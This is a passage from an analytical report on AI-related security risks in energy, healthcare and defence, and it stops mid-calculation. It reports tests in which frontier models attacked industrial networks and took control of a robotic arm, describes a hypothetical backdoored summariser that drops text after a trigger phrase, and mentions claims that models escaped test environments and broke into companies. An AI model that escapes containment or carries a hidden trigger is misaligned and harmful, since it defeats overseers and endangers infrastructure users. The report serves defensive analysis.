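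Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and that new models appear several times a year. This applies well to weapons, since a targeting model used by a few dozen crews could do far more harm than an office assistant with thousands of users, yet the deadline might cover only the assistant. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a programme for fiscal 2027 for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. These reports could begin to supply the missing operational evidence, at least to people with access to them.

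### Should security rules slow deployment?

In his January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't always behave as intended. He set up a Barrier Removal Board to deal with anything that slows AI adoption, Lawfare reports, but he also defined responsible AI as including secure use.

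The risk of delay is easiest to see in air defence, where troops without a way to stop drones are in danger every day that an approval is pending. In late September Hegseth ordered officials to weigh that risk alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must reuse other services' test results and explain any refusal in writing, and they can issue interim approvals if tests point to a low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

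Security rules can also keep useful products out of military use. If companies struggle to meet CMMC's current standards, extra rules for AI could drive away small suppliers and leave the military dependent on a few large ones. Congress told the department to weigh slower development against better security.

Commanders can't rely on a system if they don't know how it fails. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said that people must first have confidence that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Bastian similarly wants red teams to test ground vehicles thoroughly before the Army deploys them at full scale. The time saved by skipping that test could be lost if the enemy found a weakness first and the Army had to withdraw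 every vehicle with the same software.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because Hegseth's interim approvals still depend on tests. It is harder to settle whether those tests include an opponent. Reusing another unit's results makes sense for a radio's range or a battery's safety, which don't change because an enemy has studied them. But a detector can become easier to deceive as soon as the enemy captures one, which makes old results less reliable.

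An interim approval is easiest to justify when a mistake would do limited harm and commanders can restrict early use. A sensor that warns soldiers of drones could enter service while red-team tests continue, if other lookouts stay in place. A weapon that selects its own targets after losing contact has no human check and is hard to recall, so the case for testing it against an active opponent before it enters service is much stronger.

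## How much do attackers who use AI change the risk?

Every AI model runs on ordinary computers, and many of the attacks described so far depend on breaking into them. Someone who wants to falsify meter readings, add false images to a hospital's archive or edit a detector's weights usually has to get past passwords, firewalls and separated networks first. AI can help with that step whatever the attacker plans to do next, including at sites that own no AI. It can also shorten the time between the break-in and the damage, which weakens every layer that relies on a person noticing an alarm and acting on it.

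### How fast can AI break in?

The consultancy Booz Allen had leading AI models attack a laboratory plant with hundreds of office and industrial devices, arranged in guarded layers like those of a working factory. The models achieved all eight goals the testers set, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In the last test, the models found a robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. The testers told the models where the network's boundaries lay but gave them no engineering documents or advice on industrial equipment.

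One model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes, possibly less time than staff need to investigate the first alarm. Booz Allen made the models wait for a person's approval before any physical action, a step a real attacker could skip. Firewalls and separated networks slowed the models or gave warnings, and a local setting once blocked a remote command to start a motor. However, the models often found another route.

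A single gateway in the plant had open connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had found, so access to the gateway gave access to all of them. The model could also have sent commands to the controllers while showing operators false readings. In another test, a model identified a protective relay as critical to safety and worked out a possible way to take control of it.

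The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal functions. A skilled engineer could have done the same, but the work used to take several specialists and days of effort.

Downloadable models seem to be much less capable of planning such attacks than commercial ones. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes how the security company Frenos tested ten models on simulated water and power systems. Three commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, compared with 36.2% for the best downloadable model. The gap matters because companies can watch for misuse of the commercial models they run and ban users, whereas nobody supervises a downloaded copy. However, Frenos supplied the information about the targets, and some plans left out necessary steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have.

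### AI in real intrusions

Dragos, a company that specialises in OT security, investigated an AI-assisted campaign in 2025 and 2026 against several government organisations in Mexico, including a water utility that serves the Monterrey area. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to explore office systems, write tools and steal passwords. Claude identified a system connected to the utility's controls as a valuable target without being told to look for one, but the attempt to get from there into the control systems failed. Dragos found that AI had sped up known methods and had not produced new ones.

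In August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* of a campaign against Siemens S7 controllers, which are PLCs used in energy, water, manufacturing and other industries. The attackers look for controllers exposed to the internet and use AI to write scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The agencies observed reconnaissance and capability development. The attackers read data from controllers and changed some data, possibly as a test or to prepare for later disruption.

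The agencies reported no destruction by this campaign, but some coverage gave a different impression. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*, for example, described the malware as already hitting US infrastructure. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

Most of the agencies' advice is basic. They tell owners to list their controllers, take them off the internet, install patches, restrict access and monitor for unusual activity. The advice is basic because the attackers rely on known flaws, weak or default passwords and exposed equipment. AI makes a script quicker to write, but the script still has to reach a controller, so disconnecting the controller stops it whether a person or an AI wrote it. Disconnecting a controller is also often quicker than patching it. Some owners may not know that their controllers are exposed, because a contractor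 set up the remote access.

The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required", but they give no measurements and don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. Their advisory is good evidence that attackers are using AI against industrial equipment, but much weaker evidence of how much it helps them.

The attacks that did physical damage in 2026 have no publicly known connection with AI. Intruders disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, according to Help Net Security, or 12, according to Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days*. Hackers also shut down a British power plant for four days, but LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days* reports that the plant was too small for its loss to endanger the wider grid.

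| Case | Known use of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen's laboratory test | Models carried out the attack | Control of a robotic arm |
| Mexican water utility | Finding targets and writing tools | Access to office systems, but not to controls |
| Siemens controllers in the US | Writing scripts | Reconnaissance and testing |
| US water utilities | None made public | Flooding and loss of pressure |
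| Small UK generator | None made public | Four days offline |

Investigators can't always tell whether a person or a model chose a command, so AI may have played a part that nobody has reported. Its effect would also be hard to find in yearly attack totals. The security company Waterfall counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, and the war between the US and Iran would probably have raised the number in 2026 even without AI.

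### Could AI cause a catastrophic blackout?

Matthew van der Merwe examined an extreme case in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published in July 2026 by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. He estimates that a cyberattack on the grid would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage, or about $140 per person per day.

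GovAI estimates that such a blackout, with a hundred million people losing power for a week, would be about 10,000 times larger than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. As a rough check, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut off about 225,000 customers for one to six hours, according to LMU's *Ukraine Power Grid* (2026), which is at most 1.35 million customer-hours. The larger blackout would total 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much. That ratio would be lower if each Ukrainian customer were counted as a household of several people, and higher if outages shorter than six hours were counted at their actual length.

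The report considers two ways to cause the blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could trigger a cascade, in which one failure overloads other parts of the grid, and then keep operators from restoring power. GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make either method easy. The main limit is attackers' capacity to combine many skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

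Attacks on many sites are harder to keep secret. If the preparations at each of 100 sites had an independent 2% chance of discovery, the attackers would have only a 13% chance of going unnoticed at every site, and a discovery at one site could alert the others.

However, attackers can hit hundreds of targets at once when the targets are alike. In October 2026 hackers raised the temperature in the refrigerators of about 700 French supermarkets, and in early November they struck shops in several other European countries. In the preceding days, a security firm had seen attempts to log in to one make of refrigeration controller, mostly with the factory's default passwords. Power companies guard their equipment better, and it is more varied, so an attacker would need different methods for different sites.

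AI could eventually weaken this limit. An attacker can copy a capable AI agent at little cost, whereas a human specialist takes years to train. But the copies would still need access to each site and knowledge of its equipment.

GovAI considers the scenario a poor trigger for costly precautions aimed at this one danger, though it doesn't rule the scenario out. AI good enough to let unskilled attackers coordinate the whole operation would probably already pose worse risks elsewhere. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack. Outside a war, they hold back mainly because they fear retaliation or escalation, so better AI might not change their decision.

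GovAI thinks an attack causing $10 billion of damage would be qualitatively easier, and this may be a more useful warning level. At the same cost per person, that damage would equal a week without power for 10 million people. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models even smaller attacks, on single utilities. In its scenario for a large utility, about a million customers lose power.

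### Ransomware in hospitals

Criminals attack hospitals mainly with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. In the third quarter of 2026, ransomware attacks on the health sector rose 40% from the previous quarter and had more than doubled in a year, according to Comparitech figures in National Law Review's *Ransomware Attacks Against the Health Care Industry Doubled Over the Past Year*. The sector suffered more than three attacks a day, though the count includes drug manufacturers and billing companies.

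A hospital that loses its computers may have to stop treating people. A ransomware attack on the University of Mississippi Medical Center closed clinics across the state, cancelled planned procedures and cut off access to electronic records, according to Fox News' *Hospital cyberattacks threaten patient safety*. ICT&health's *Cyberaanvallen op ziekenhuizen* describes a 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, that delayed thousands of appointments and procedures. The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026) cites a count of more than 65 attacks that disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026. That count is far below Comparitech's totals, so either most attacks don't interrupt treatment or much of the disruption goes unrecorded.

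Estimates of deaths are less certain. The security vendor Trellix cites research in which inpatient mortality rose 29% at hospitals hit by cyberattacks, according to TechTarget's *Cyberthreat actors shift from ransomware to patient extortion*. Delayed emergency care can kill, but Trellix sells protection against these attacks, and the figure combines several kinds of incident.

Criminals use AI in the early stages of attacks to write convincing emails, scan networks in minutes and try stolen passwords on a large scale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Qilin ransomware racks up 168 healthcare victims*, which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. Many of these attacks target virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff log in from outside. The insurance broker Willis blames AI for much of a 24% rise in cyberattacks in 2026, and says that a fifth of reports came from the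 health sector. In El Español's *Los ciberataques crecen un 24% en lo que va de año* (2026), Willis's head of cyber risk says that 40% of its policy wordings had required a human attacker, and that insurers have since had to cover attacks by AI alone. The change shows that insurers expect such attacks, but not how often they have happened.

Longer records make it harder to credit AI with most of the growth. The security company Orange Cyberdefense tracked about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion across all industries in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, an average increase of 36% a year. It recorded 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, an account of a *Financial Times* article. If that pace continues, the total for 2026 will be about 10,000, 41% more than in 2025. AI may have contributed to the increase, but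 extortion was growing almost as fast before 2026.

Hospitals could also suffer from an attack aimed at someone else. WannaCry, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), spread to more than 150 countries in 2017 and disrupted hospitals. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that it did about $1 billion of damage, and that a worse version could have done around $100 billion. A worm needs much less coordination than a grid attack because it finds new victims by itself. According to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers a runaway attack of this kind, with some help from AI, the worst reasonable scenario.

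Few hospitals seem ready to work without their computers for long. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* reports a survey of 284 people who buy cybersecurity for European hospitals. In it, 59% were confident that their hospital could operate safely for 24 hours without electronic records, and 14% were confident about 72 hours. Only a quarter reported a full practice run in the past year. Clinicians who revert from a medical AI to ordinary procedures still need the patient's records, and ransomware can take away the AI and the records at once.

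Three French blood banks had a better fallback. On 2 November 2026, hackers got in through a refrigeration supplier and raised the temperature settings of cold rooms, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack hits French blood banks* (2026). Alarms alerted staff, who were on duty day and night and moved the blood to refrigerators that were not connected, a spokesperson said in *French blood banks hit alongside cyberattack on European supermarkets* (2026). The banks lost no blood. The fallback worked because the alarms sounded and warming takes time, but an attack that switched off a ventilator would leave staff much less time to respond.

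### Military networks and contractors

Armed forces and their suppliers publish little about attacks against them. The five agencies warn that defence factories also use Siemens S7 controllers and could become targets, but they don't list defence among the sectors the campaign has targeted most.

Espionage may be the greater concern. An intruder who stole a target-recognition model from a contractor could test attacks on it in private without capturing a drone. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) describes the warnings that followed and experts' questions about the report.

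Armed forces also attack infrastructure themselves. Caracas had a blackout during the US operation to seize President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and according to an article from Georgia Tech, the cause was manipulation of the grid's control systems. The fear of retaliation that GovAI describes offers little protection once fighting has begun.

### Will AI run the attacks by itself?

Some warnings go far beyond these cases. In a 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* compares nuclear weapons with an AI that could carry out an entire attack on critical infrastructure.

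Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, told the *Financial Times* that the threat is less serious than people like to imagine but worse than most realise. He thinks theoretical catastrophes distract from the states and criminals who already use AI. He also expects attacks on industrial systems to kill people, because abilities that once belonged to intelligence services are spreading to other groups. The attackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 had spent six months studying how the operators worked, according to Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*. Lee argues that they could now put what they learned into a model and attack on a larger scale.

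He is also concerned about the systems meant to prevent accidents. In 2017 hackers linked to Russia attacked the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Their malware unexpectedly shut the plant down, which may have prevented a major accident.

Orange Cyberdefense found that none of the 7,500 extortion cases it tracked in 2026 was an automated attack led by AI, though some of the attackers may have used AI tools. This is useful evidence about criminals, but it covers only extortion, so it can't rule out AI-run espionage or sabotage. AI agents have also carried out attacks without a malicious operator. In POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy describes incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped from test environments and broke into several companies on their own.

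AI can already do more than most criminals use it for. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, told the *Financial Times* that few attackers will spend money finding an unknown software flaw if they can trick someone into giving them a password for free. He suspects that China, Russia and the US are saving advanced methods for later, and outsiders see only the ones they use. Counts of past incidents are therefore a better guide to the risk from criminals than to the risk from states.

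Kate, a technical director at the NCSC, told Powell in an interview for BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, that AI had made attacks faster without making them much more sophisticated. Defenders had quickly stopped some attacks that they believed AI had written, because the attackers lacked expertise.

### AI for defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because it was so good at finding flaws, and offered more than 150 companies and the US government $100 million in credits to test it, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*.

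On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order meant to spread such tools. The order set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity and told prosecutors to prioritise crimes committed with AI (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The clearinghouse, which the White House launched on 14 July as Gold Eagle (S&P Global, 2026), coordinates the search for software flaws, checks them and helps distribute patches. Agencies must also help organisations such as rural hospitals and local utilities, which often can't afford specialists, to get AI tools.

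The order also created a framework for AI developers to work with the government before they release their most capable models. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A developer can therefore still release a dangerous model.

After a flaw is found, someone still has to write, test and install the patch. Lee told Cyber Daily that most industrial companies still wait for next year's budget and then begin a two-year project. Updating too quickly can also cause failures. US officials blamed hurried software updates for failures in November 2026 that cut off Microsoft email in 70 countries, stopped US air traffic and disrupted a classified NSA network, though Microsoft attributed its own failure to an internal technical and network-capacity problem. No attacker was involved, but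 hundreds of British hospitals and surgeries couldn't confirm appointments or see patient information.

Kate expects that defenders will need automatic responses to attacks that move faster than people can react, but she wants strict limits on what the software may do. Cutting off a suspicious office laptop does little harm, while disconnecting a substation by mistake could cause the blackout the operator was trying to prevent. A defensive model that reads emails or files is also exposed to prompt injection, so a utility should restrict the model's permissions as tightly as those of any other AI agent.

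## Do the three sectors really need different defences?

Energy, healthcare and defence face many of the same attacks on their AI, but they have different attackers and different ways to recover. The table compares the three sectors using their threat profiles.

| | Energy | Healthcare | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attackers | States, criminals, activists, market cheats | Criminals, companies seeking profit, insiders, extremists, states | States, armed groups, insiders and suppliers working for them |
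| Access needed | Ranges from a weather feed to control of meters or training data | Ranges from one false note or scan to training data that many staff handle | Often none to any computer, because the enemy can repaint vehicles and plant documents |
| Speed of harm | An hour or less for a misled controller, a day for a false forecast | Hours or days for a dangerous drug, months for a missed cancer | Seconds for a weapon acting alone, weeks for a distorted plan |
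| Time to detection | Hours for a forecast, longer for a false picture of the grid | Minutes for an obvious prescribing error, months or never for an omission | Sometimes only when the hidden force attacks |
| Fallback | Relays, fixed limits and manual operation | Clinicians working without AI, if they still have the patient's records | Good for analysts and drivers, poor for a drone out of contact |
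| Public evidence | Simulations on standard test grids | Laboratory tests of models and trials with clinicians | A few field tests, mostly on civilian models; military results are secret |

Each column covers a wide range, because a single hospital or utility runs several very different systems.

### One poisoned model in three sectors

Suppose a software company sells a language model to a utility, a hospital and an army, and each uses it to summarise documents. Someone at the company has planted a backdoor that makes the model omit any text that follows a certain rare phrase. Researchers have planted simpler backdoors by adding about 250 documents to a model's training data.

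Checks before installation would be much the same in all three places and would probably fail in the same way, because the company itself published the poisoned file and ordinary tests wouldn't contain the phrase.

At the utility, the phrase appears in a supplier's maintenance notice, just before a warning that one of a town's three supply lines is out of service. The summary omits the warning, so an operator prepares to disconnect a second line for repairs, which would overload the third. Software that calculates power flows before a line is switched has the best chance of preventing this, because it gets the state of the grid from meters rather than the summary. A relay would act later and might protect the last line by cutting off the town's power.

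At the hospital, the phrase comes before a mention of kidney cancer in a letter from an outside clinic. Prescribing rules can't catch an omission, so the best chance of catching it is to have a second model, from another supplier and with a different base model, summarise the same letters. Checking by hand would help less. If the phrase appeared in 20 letters and staff compared a random 2% of summaries with the originals, they would have only a one in three chance of seeing a faulty summary.

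The army's enemy can deliver the phrase most easily, because intelligence staff collect what the enemy writes. It could put the phrase in its own routine reports, before any mention of a tank unit it wants to hide. A second model would help too, but a unit at the front may lack the computing power to run one. Drone images of the tanks may work better, unless the enemy has camouflaged the tanks or cut the data link.

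The most promising layer in each sector is one that the supplier had no part in. But each sector needs a different layer, because a hospital has no use for a power-flow calculation and a drone can't find a missing diagnosis.

A shared supplier also gives defenders one advantage, because a customer that finds the backdoor can warn the others. If 300 organisations used the model and each had an independent 1% chance of finding the backdoor in a given year, there would be a 95% chance that at least one found it. The rest would benefit only if they heard about it and knew that their own products contained the same model. Thapa and colleagues recommend keeping an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, data and services inside a product, and agreeing in advance how to notify vendors and other users. They consider the tools for making these lists immature and caution that knowing a model's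 origin doesn't prove that it behaves safely. An army that found the backdoor might also keep its discovery secret so that the enemy would go on relying on it.

### Sector or system?

Four differences between the sectors support planning defences separately. Grid engineers can use physics to calculate in advance what opening a power line will do, whereas doctors have no equation that gives the right diagnosis. Only the military routinely faces an opponent who builds the objects its AI must recognise. Regulators ask for different evidence in each sector, and each sector has its own ways of working without AI.

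The case against sector-specific defences is that a single sector contains very different systems. An infusion pump in which a model sets the drug dose would act on a patient continuously, much as a voltage controller acts on a grid, and a person might be too slow to correct it. A utility's office assistant has more in common with a hospital's than with a voltage controller. Both read emails from strangers, so both need protection against prompt injection and tight limits on what they can send. Staff in either place may also paste confidential material into a chatbot their employer hasn't approved, a practice known as shadow AI.

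The table groups systems by their authority, meaning what they can do without a person.

| Authority | Energy | Healthcare | Defence | Most useful layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises or drafts | Office assistant | Record summariser | Intelligence summariser | Narrow permissions, comparison with the original documents |
| Recommends an action | Control-room assistant | Clinical decision support | Target recommendation | Separate evidence, and time to consider it |
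| Acts by itself | Voltage controller | AI-controlled infusion pump | Drone out of contact | Fixed limits, a cut-off that doesn't use the model |

An AI system's risk depends on its connections as well as its authority. An assistant that reads only published manuals is harder for an attacker to reach than one that reads incoming mail, even if both do the same job. A model that can send commands to one pump can do less damage than one that can update every pump in a hospital.

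What a system is allowed to do and what it connects to are therefore a better guide than its sector to which layers it needs. Sector knowledge is still necessary to make those layers work. A fixed limit on an infusion pump depends on the drug and the patient's weight, while a limit on a power line depends on how much current it can carry. The safe response to a suspected attack differs even more between sectors. Stopping a pump could kill a patient who depends on the drug, disconnecting a line could black out a town, and landing a drone could give the enemy a copy of its AI model.

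### The five-dimension alternative

Thapa and colleagues propose a more developed framework for looking past sector boundaries, based on five "risk dynamics" that can occur together or in any order. They argue that sorting risks by type of attack, or by stage in a model's life, doesn't explain how a local fault becomes a wider failure. The table applies the five dynamics to the poisoned model described above and gives the number of sources the researchers found for each. A source can count towards more than one.

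| Dimension | Question | In the poisoned-model example | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What can attackers and defenders newly do with AI? | AI writes plausible notices that contain the phrase | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | How can an attacker get in through data, models or suppliers? | The backdoor arrives with the company's model | 65 |
| Cross-system propagation | How does a failure spread? | Three organisations install the same model | 23 |
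| Control authority | Who really controls the outcome under pressure? | An operator acts on the summary without reading the notice | 40 |
| Response capacity | Can the organisation detect, contain and recover from the failure? | The hospital has nobody who can investigate a language model | 35 |

The framework's main advantage is that it connects technical faults with the people and organisations around them. A test of the model alone would miss the operator's haste and the hospital's lack of expertise. The framework also leads Thapa and colleagues to recommend "bounded deployment", in which operators restrict an AI system's permissions and connections, keep its actions visible and reversible, and require human approval where needed. They would make this the default for actions that are dangerous or can't be undone. A utility could apply it by letting an assistant read procedures and suggest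 a switching plan, while separate software checks the plan and only a person can carry it out.

The framework has not yet been shown to find more risks than older methods. Thapa and colleagues chose the five dimensions first, divided each into ten narrower questions and then sorted their sources by those 50 questions. Almost any relevant source would fit somewhere, and the researchers acknowledge that this method may favour risks that match their categories. A fair test would give one group of engineers the framework and another an ordinary list of attacks, then compare the risks each group found in the same system.

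Sectors still matter. The review covers energy and healthcare but not defence, where an enemy may shape the data and secrecy limits what organisations can share. Organisations also need facts that the five questions don't supply, such as a safe drug dose or a power line's capacity. The questions work best as a checklist for finding gaps between organisations, alongside a threat profile for the particular system.

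Another approach applies the same catalogues to every sector. Carroll's *Strengthening AI Critical Infrastructure Security with the MIT AI Risk Repository* combines two of them. MITRE ATLAS lists the techniques that attackers use against AI, in 14 categories from reconnaissance to impact. The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies risks by cause and area of harm. Its causal categories cover whether a person or an AI was responsible, whether the harm was intentional and whether it arose before or after deployment.

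Carroll lists typical AI uses in the 16 sectors that the US treats as critical infrastructure, but the worked example does not compare the sectors. In it, Carroll searches the MIT repository and ATLAS for "poisoning". The search returned three of the repository's 1,520 entries and five ATLAS techniques. Only one of the five, "Poison Training Data", concerns what a model learns. The other four are conventional network attacks and manipulation of search results, which appeared because the word is in their names or descriptions.

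Carroll chose poisoning partly because it can be cheap, citing an estimate that altering 0.01% of a dataset could cost as little as $60. The harm depends on what the model does and who relies on it. A utility, a hospital and an army get the same results when they search the catalogues for "poisoning", so the catalogues can't show which attack matters most in a particular place. They can help an engineer who knows little about security find attacks worth considering, although Carroll did not test this with engineers.

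### When one sector's failure reaches another

Separate plans for each sector can overlook dependencies the sectors share. Hospitals and military bases both need electricity, so an attack on a utility's AI could harm them even if their own systems were secure. On-site backup generators can meet part of that need for a time, but they don't restore power to a telecoms network or a distant data centre. A hospital could then lose its AI and its electronic records at the same time.

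Engineers have long known that infrastructure can fail together through physical links, data links, shared locations, or rules and markets. Thapa and colleagues argue that AI adds links through shared software. For example, a poisoned demand forecast could lead to too little generation, which could overload lines and trip relays across a wide area. They also describe how AI systems meant to protect equipment can react to one another and make a disturbance worse. Errors can spread through software before anyone has read the first alarm, much faster than physical failures, which often take hours to spread.

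Shared models and shared cloud services fail in different ways. A cloud outage can stop every customer that depends on the service, even without an attacker, as in the Microsoft failure of November 2026. With a backdoored model, the attacker must get the trigger to each target, which makes simultaneous harm harder to arrange. The harm is also harder to notice, because a single wrong answer is less obvious than an outage.

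Dependence on electricity is well established, but Thapa and colleagues describe the evidence on AI spreading failures between systems as sparse, and they present many of the routes by which this could happen as plausible rather than observed. A hypothetical cascade doesn't justify rebuilding a utility's network. A cheaper first step is to trace what each fallback depends on. If a hospital's replacement for a cloud-based assistant runs on the same cloud, the hospital has no fallback when that cloud fails. Joint exercises between a hospital, its electricity supplier and its software vendors could reveal such shared dependencies before an emergency.

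### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets one cybersecurity requirement for all "high-risk" AI but uses different rules to decide which grid systems and which medical systems count as high-risk. It leaves out systems used exclusively by the military.

| | Grid AI | Medical AI | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it is high-risk | When it serves as a safety component in running the electricity supply | When it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment | Excluded if its use is exclusively military |
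| When the requirement starts | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Never |

The European Commission's *Article 15* sets a broad requirement for high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, evasion attacks and theft of confidential information. They can use backup plans to make a system more robust against faults.

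The article sets no fixed threshold, such as a maximum success rate for attacks, so the level of protection required depends on the circumstances. It also covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers study both as threats to robustness, because either can change a model's output. A provider needs evidence that its system can withstand both, since a model that works despite a faulty sensor may still fail when an attacker chooses the false reading.

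For the grid, much depends on what counts as a safety component, a category that the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls a "narrow gateway". Draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* include AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. They exclude demand forecasts, outage warnings and software that monitors the grid's networks for intruders.

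The European Commission's treatment of forecasts in its draft is questionable. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast of grid imbalances could affect stability and disrupt supply, but excludes such forecasts because the link to harm is not direct. Yet in the blackout simulation by Chao and colleagues, a slightly wrong forecast made a restoration plan fail. The Commission also points out that a false outage warning wouldn't cause an outage, but it doesn't consider that an attacker could suppress a true warning.

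These examples may change because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May, before the latest amendments took effect. The amended Act excludes AI used only for convenience or efficiency, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. It could therefore cover a utility's learned voltage controller even if the vendor sold it to save energy.

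Medical AI counts as high-risk if it meets two conditions described in the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*. It must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product must need an assessment by an outside body before sale. Diagnostic software often meets both. AI scribes are disputed, according to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), because some only draft a note for a doctor to review, though opinion is moving towards treating them as medical devices. Their classification matters for security because hospitals may later train other models on their notes. A general chatbot that its developer doesn't offer for medical use probably wouldn't count as high-risk, even if patients ask it about their medicines.

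The AI Act's military exclusion covers AI that companies sell or armed forces use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* quotes it. The reasons in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* include the special status of defence policy and the role of international law. Because of the word "exclusively", if a company sells the same model to a hospital and an army, the Act can still cover the hospital's use, but not the army's. The army might benefit from a safer product but would have no right to demand one. Verfassungsblog also warns that national security is hard to separate from public security, which could cause disputes over AI that guards civilian power stations.

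The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The grid requirement now starts 16 months later than planned and the medical one a year later, so neither applies yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so late standards won't automatically delay the rules again.

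Older systems may be exempt from the rules for much longer. If a manufacturer sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Because grid equipment is rarely replaced, a component installed in 2027 could still be running without these protections in the late 2030s. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

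The amendments do more to address shared suppliers. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Breaking this duty can lead to a fine. Free open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models, so a small open-source image classifier could enter a medical product without such an agreement. Providers of general-purpose models must already publish a summary of their training content, but it is unlikely to reveal a few hundred poisoned documents.

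Some products can meet the cybersecurity requirement through another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027. It covers products that connect to a network, including PLCs with remote monitoring, according to Mondaq's *Does The EU Cyber Resilience Act Apply To Your Product?*. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities and keep a record of software components. Counting this work towards both laws could spare them duplication, but patching a controller's software doesn't show that its model can resist a false sensor reading. The European Union limits the shortcut to requirements covered by the manufacturer's declaration of conformity, so its value will depend on how carefully that declaration addresses attacks on the model.

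Industry has pressed for a more sector-based approach. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomed the decision to move machinery from the AI Act's main requirements to its own safety law, which the trade group expects to save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. The group complained that medical devices remain under both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. Duplicate paperwork is costly for small companies, but the two laws don't cover identical risks. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection, so that companies can skip the duplicate duties. Machinery makers will still face AI requirements, because their own law must include corresponding ones by August 2028.

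## When do several layers protect better than one?

Several layers protect better than one when they miss different attacks. If they tend to miss the same attacks, an extra layer may add cost but little protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A simple calculation shows that a layer's worth depends on the other layers as well as on its own quality.

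### The arithmetic

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack does harm only if all three miss it. If the layers are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the combined miss rate is

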